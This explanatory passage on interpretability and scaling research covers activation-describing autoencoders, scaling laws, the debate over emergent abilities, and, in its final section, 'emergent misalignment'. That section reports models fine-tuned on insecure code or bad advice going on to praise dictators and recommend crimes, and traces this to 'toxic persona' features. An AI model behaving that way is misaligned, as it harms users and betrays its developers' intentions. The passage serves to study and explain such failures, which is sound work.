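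A more ambitious tool describes activations in whole paragraphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives one activation vector from the residual stream and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and outputs an estimate of the vector. Training rewards the first copy when the estimate is close to the original, so the first copy learns to include the information the second needs.

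The reconstructions score between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 means guessing the average vector every time and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. In principle, the two copies could reach such a score with a code that means nothing to people. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of text and then penalise the first copy for straying too far from normal writing.

Researchers used a tool that describes a model's activations in words to study how Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the tool's description of the activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers edited the description, changing *rabbit* to *mouse*, *habit* to *house* and *carrots* to *cheese*. They converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations.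 About half the time, the model then dropped its original rhyme and wrote about a mouse or a house instead. The description had therefore captured something that affects what the model writes, though probably not the whole plan.

Descriptions can also contain false details. For a text about a dynasty, the tool might mention a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these false claims usually get the general theme right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Anthropic already uses in its monitoring tools that put activations into words, but Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

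A description of an activation also differs from a circuit. It can show that the model represents a rabbit at the end of the line, but not how earlier layers produced that representation or how later layers will use it. And the tool that writes the description is a large language model, so we have explained one network with the help of another that we don't understand.

For some purposes, this may not matter much. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before the first foreign word appeared. This led the researchers to the cause without tracing any circuits. Someone had translated the prompts in some of the training data into English but left the replies in the original language.

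## Comparisons across model sizes and training runs: abilities that appear suddenly

Researchers can also study language models without looking inside them, by comparing many models. As models grow, their average loss falls so smoothly that a short formula predicts it. But specific abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, have sometimes seemed to appear suddenly, and researchers have argued for years about whether these jumps are real.

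### A formula with no neurons in it

A scaling law relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it learns from. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most common form, which in simpler letters is

loss = E + A/p^a + B/d^b

In this formula, p is the number of parameters and d is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five numbers by training models of various sizes and fitting the curve. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The computation needed for training is proportional to p × d.

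If a and b are both 1/3, making the model eight times larger and training it on eight times as much text halves the part of the loss above E, but training takes 64 times as much computing power. Halving that part of the loss again requires another 64-fold increase in computing power.

A scaling law is an effective theory, since it predicts the loss from two summary variables without describing individual neurons. Unlike the law for the overlap in a Hopfield network, scaling laws come from fitting curves to measurements, so they don't explain how a network achieves its loss.

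Scaling laws also describe only well-trained models. Lourie and colleagues trained small models, starting from 4 million parameters, with many different combinations of settings such as the learning rate, and kept the best results at each size. They couldn't find a reliable law with 4 or 16 combinations per size, but it was visible with 64 and accurate with 256. Such details may explain why the two most influential studies disagreed. Kaplan and others (2020) concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, while Hoffmann and others (2022) concluded that the two should grow at the same rate.

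Even a perfect scaling law wouldn't be enough to predict which abilities a model will have, because the loss it predicts is an average over every kind of text. Suppose one training token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 80%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.22, but the average loss falls by only 0.0004, so someone watching the average wouldn't notice that the model had learned to add. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) drew attention to this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities.

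### Abilities that smaller models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Performance typically stays close to chance until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it.

Three-digit addition became a standard example of an ability that appears suddenly. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, report that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The jump from 8% to 80% was very surprising at the time, but these are early models, and current ones do such sums easily.

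A failure at one size could be just as misleading, because a larger model might succeed. One test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that part of the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM kept that part of the design and later beat chance with 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues don't treat these sizes as fixed, since a smaller model might acquire the same ability from better data.

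This meaning of "emergent" is quite different from the older one in complexity science. Wei and colleagues compare models of different sizes. Krakauer and colleagues criticised this usage, and ask instead whether a single network has a simpler description that predicts its behaviour. Suppose a model became large enough to memorise the answers to all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers. Its accuracy might jump, but there would be no simple description of how it adds. A model could get better at addition gradually while using a method as simple as the clock algorithm. Berti and colleagues therefore regard a sudden jump as neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the older sense.

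An even broader sense of "emergent" covers everything a network learns. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that people design only a network's structure and training algorithm, and then discover what it can do.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If each token is independently right with probability q, the whole answer is right with probability q^5.

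| Each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

The model improves steadily from token to token, but anyone who looks only at the middle column sees an ability appear almost from nothing. (Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the tokens aren't really independent.)

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each token right 20% of the time gets one five-token answer in 3,125 completely right, so on a 100-question test it would score zero about 97% of the time and appear to have no ability at all.

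Multiple-choice tests can create jumps in another way, because they usually give full marks if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. With two options, a rise in the right option's probability from 49% to 51% turns a wrong answer into a right one.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models grew, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell steadily. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. Of the cases that Wei had listed as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% were scored by exact match or multiple choice. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly just by choosing a strict enough score.

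This is strong evidence that many of the jumps depend on the scoring. They can still matter in practice, because a sum with one wrong digit is of little use. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 may have only one token wrong, but it is off by 7,000. Whole-answer accuracy is a good measure of whether the model is useful, but it doesn't reliably show whether something inside the model changed abruptly.

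Berti and colleagues also object to how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps in part of their analysis. That part counted a result as a jump only if the total improvement was more than 100 times the typical step from one model to the next. For four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the ratio would be only 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. This objection doesn't apply to the 92% figure, which comes from cases that people had labelled by hand.

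Performance on real tests is less predictable than it would be if scoring alone explained the jumps. In that case, we could measure how often small models get each token right, extrapolate to larger models, and raise the result to the fifth power for a five-token answer. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found that only 39% of tasks closely followed a simple linear law relating performance to loss. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also describes predictions for individual tasks as much noisier than predictions of loss, though it cites work that found simple laws under controlled conditions.

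### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues replied to Schaeffer and colleagues by comparing models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

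On eight of the tests, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. After that, their performance improved gradually, without a sudden jump.

The corner remained when Du and colleagues switched to continuous scores for the exam questions, including the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make some jumps disappear. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that gives a random option 100% probability scores 1.5 on average. If it gives each option 25% instead, it scores 0.75, but its answers are still no better than chance. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the Brier score improved before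 the loss reached the threshold, but fell below 0.75 only afterwards. A smooth improvement in a continuous score can therefore hide the point at which a model starts to do better than chance.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in small transformers that had to recall a sequence from earlier in their input. Models of different sizes mostly acquired each part of this ability at about the same loss, with one exception for the smallest model.

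A threshold in the loss is more useful than a threshold in size, because a small model can reach the same loss as a larger one by training on more text. But the loss threshold doesn't apply across models trained on different data, because their losses aren't comparable. Berti and colleagues also cite an experiment by Elhady and others (2025) in which two models had the same loss but very different abilities.

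### Same training, different seeds

Most scaling studies train one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size to add long numbers, changing only the random seed. The models were trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and tested on numbers with 40. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the 40-digit numbers and a group that mostly couldn't, with few in between.

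As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. This could mislead someone who trains only one model of each size. Suppose the chance of success is 10% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 90% for a large one. A researcher who trains one of each has an 81% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which is equally likely to appear between small and medium or between medium and large.

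There was also a real minimum size. Models with too few layers or attention heads never succeeded, whatever the seed. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated it.

Scoring can't explain the two groups, because they remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss. Two groups also appeared when they took a language model with 500 million parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output weights with random ones, and trained it further in 80 separate runs. When 10% of the training data came from a multiple-choice exam, some runs scored near zero on the exam and others at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The failing models mainly hadn't learned to answer in the right format, which makes this part of the evidence less impressive.

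In a third experiment, different seeds led models to learn different rules of grammar. The models had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and a shortcut based on word order. For "The unicorn that can sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does the unicorn that can sing move?", while a shortcut such as moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the unicorn that sing does move?" Most six-layer models followed the correct rule every time on new sentences, but some never did. Three-layer models were right about 70% of the time and seemed to follow neither rule consistently.

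These results complicate Du and colleagues' conclusion that loss determines ability. Zhao and colleagues found that the overall training loss of 80 runs formed one smooth cluster even though their abilities didn't. Loss may predict ability well except near a threshold, where a small difference early in training can determine whether the ability appears.

### Finding what changed

Test scores can't show how a network works, as the clock and pizza networks demonstrated. Comparing models is a good way to find regularities, such as scaling laws, and surprises, such as training runs that split into two groups, but researchers have to examine the networks' internal workings to explain either.

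Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, did this with the Pythia models, for which ten training runs with different seeds are available at each of five sizes. In one test, the model reads the numbers from 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. Each successful run learned this abruptly, but at a different time. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. (The clock-addition network also learned to generalise suddenly, long after it had memorised its training examples.)

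The researchers then compared copies of the model saved just before and just after it learned the task. In the later copy, one attention head attended to the previous token and another attended to a token to copy. When the researchers gave the earlier copy the later one's attention patterns, for up to 16 heads, it could do most of what the later copy could. The earlier copy mainly lacked the right attention patterns, and the rest of the network needed little further change.

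That identifies what changed but not why it changed so quickly. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial task in which each output depended on three of 16 inputs. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped each time the network found the right three inputs for one of the outputs. When the researchers nudged the network's attention towards the right inputs from the start, it learned smoothly and almost immediately. One plausible reason for the plateaus is that using only one or two of the right inputs helps little when the output depends on all three.

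### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Scoring no longer seems to explain every sudden jump. Besides the work on seeds, Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gu and others (2025) mixed a small set of biographies into a large amount of web text. When the share of biographies was too low, the model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share it memorised them well, and the change was sharp even when measured by loss.

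Some large comparisons have found no sudden transitions. Sun and Wang (2025), for example, analysed the scores of several thousand public models on 12 tests and found only gradual and sometimes uneven changes. But averaging over so many different models would hide a sudden change even if every model had one, because the changes would occur at different sizes. Their result helps predict how a typical model of a given size will perform, but it provides little information about how any one model learns.

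*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still presents the sudden appearance of abilities as contested. Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about which question to ask. Berti and colleagues propose asking, for each ability, whether a simple internal mechanism explains it. They note that researchers haven't checked this for most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed.

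### Bad code and bad behaviour

Fine-tuning can also produce unexpected behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. They called this emergent misalignment. It is emergent in CSET's broad sense because nobody trained the model to do these things, but the term doesn't imply that the behaviour appears suddenly as models get larger.

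Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model's answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The 6% figure is a better guide to how common the behaviour was across questions.

In a control experiment, the requests said that the insecure code was for a security course, and fine-tuning on it mostly didn't have this effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on secure code didn't have it either. So the flawed code wasn't enough by itself, and what it implied about the assistant's intentions seemed to matter.

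In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and got similar results with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. To find out what had changed in the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effects on misalignment.

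The most effective of these features was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A villain or a joker is more likely than a helpful assistant to write bad code, so strengthening such a character is one way to reduce the loss on the 6,000 examples, but it also changes how the model answers everything else. This fits with how easily they could undo the change. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%.

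Steering alone is weak support for this account, since pushing almost any model towards villainy should make it behave like a villain. It is more telling that subtracting the feature helped, and that its activity separated the misaligned models from the others. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the usual tests still showed no misalignment. (Shone and Dunlap's comparison of individual neurons before and after fine-tuning serves a similar purpose.)

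Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Someone would have to train a model without such stories to show that they are the cause.

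Nadaf tried to block the misalignment as it developed during fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same replies twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious, and used the differences in its activations to find a few directions that represent the kind of speaker. After normal fine-tuning, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. When he removed these directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning, the rate was zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. But removing the speaker directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples, which may be why it didn't become misaligned.

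Nadaf's model also didn't reproduce the original control result. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose. An explanation based on what the code implies about its author would predict the opposite. The author's apparent intentions may matter less in small models, or their effect may depend on details of the training.

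*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) discusses two other explanations. It cites evidence that a general change of character is easier for a model to learn than bad behaviour limited to one subject. It also describes a proposal based on superposition, in which strengthening one feature also strengthens others whose directions overlap with it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that different components could produce the same direction, so even finding that direction in several models wouldn't establish a common mechanism.

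The measured rate of misalignment also changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge or threshold, according to work cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). The paper concludes that nobody yet knows why the bad behaviour spreads so widely, partly because researchers have tested different explanations on different models and data.

One of Nadaf's experiments is a better example of how to settle the question, because the explanations predict different results. He kept the amount of bad advice the same but spread it over four subjects instead of one. If misalignment is just a side effect of learning each subject, this should reduce it. But if the model infers what kind of character would give such advice, misalignment should increase, because bad advice on four subjects is stronger evidence of a bad character. Misalignment increased, which supports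 the second explanation, though so far only in one model.
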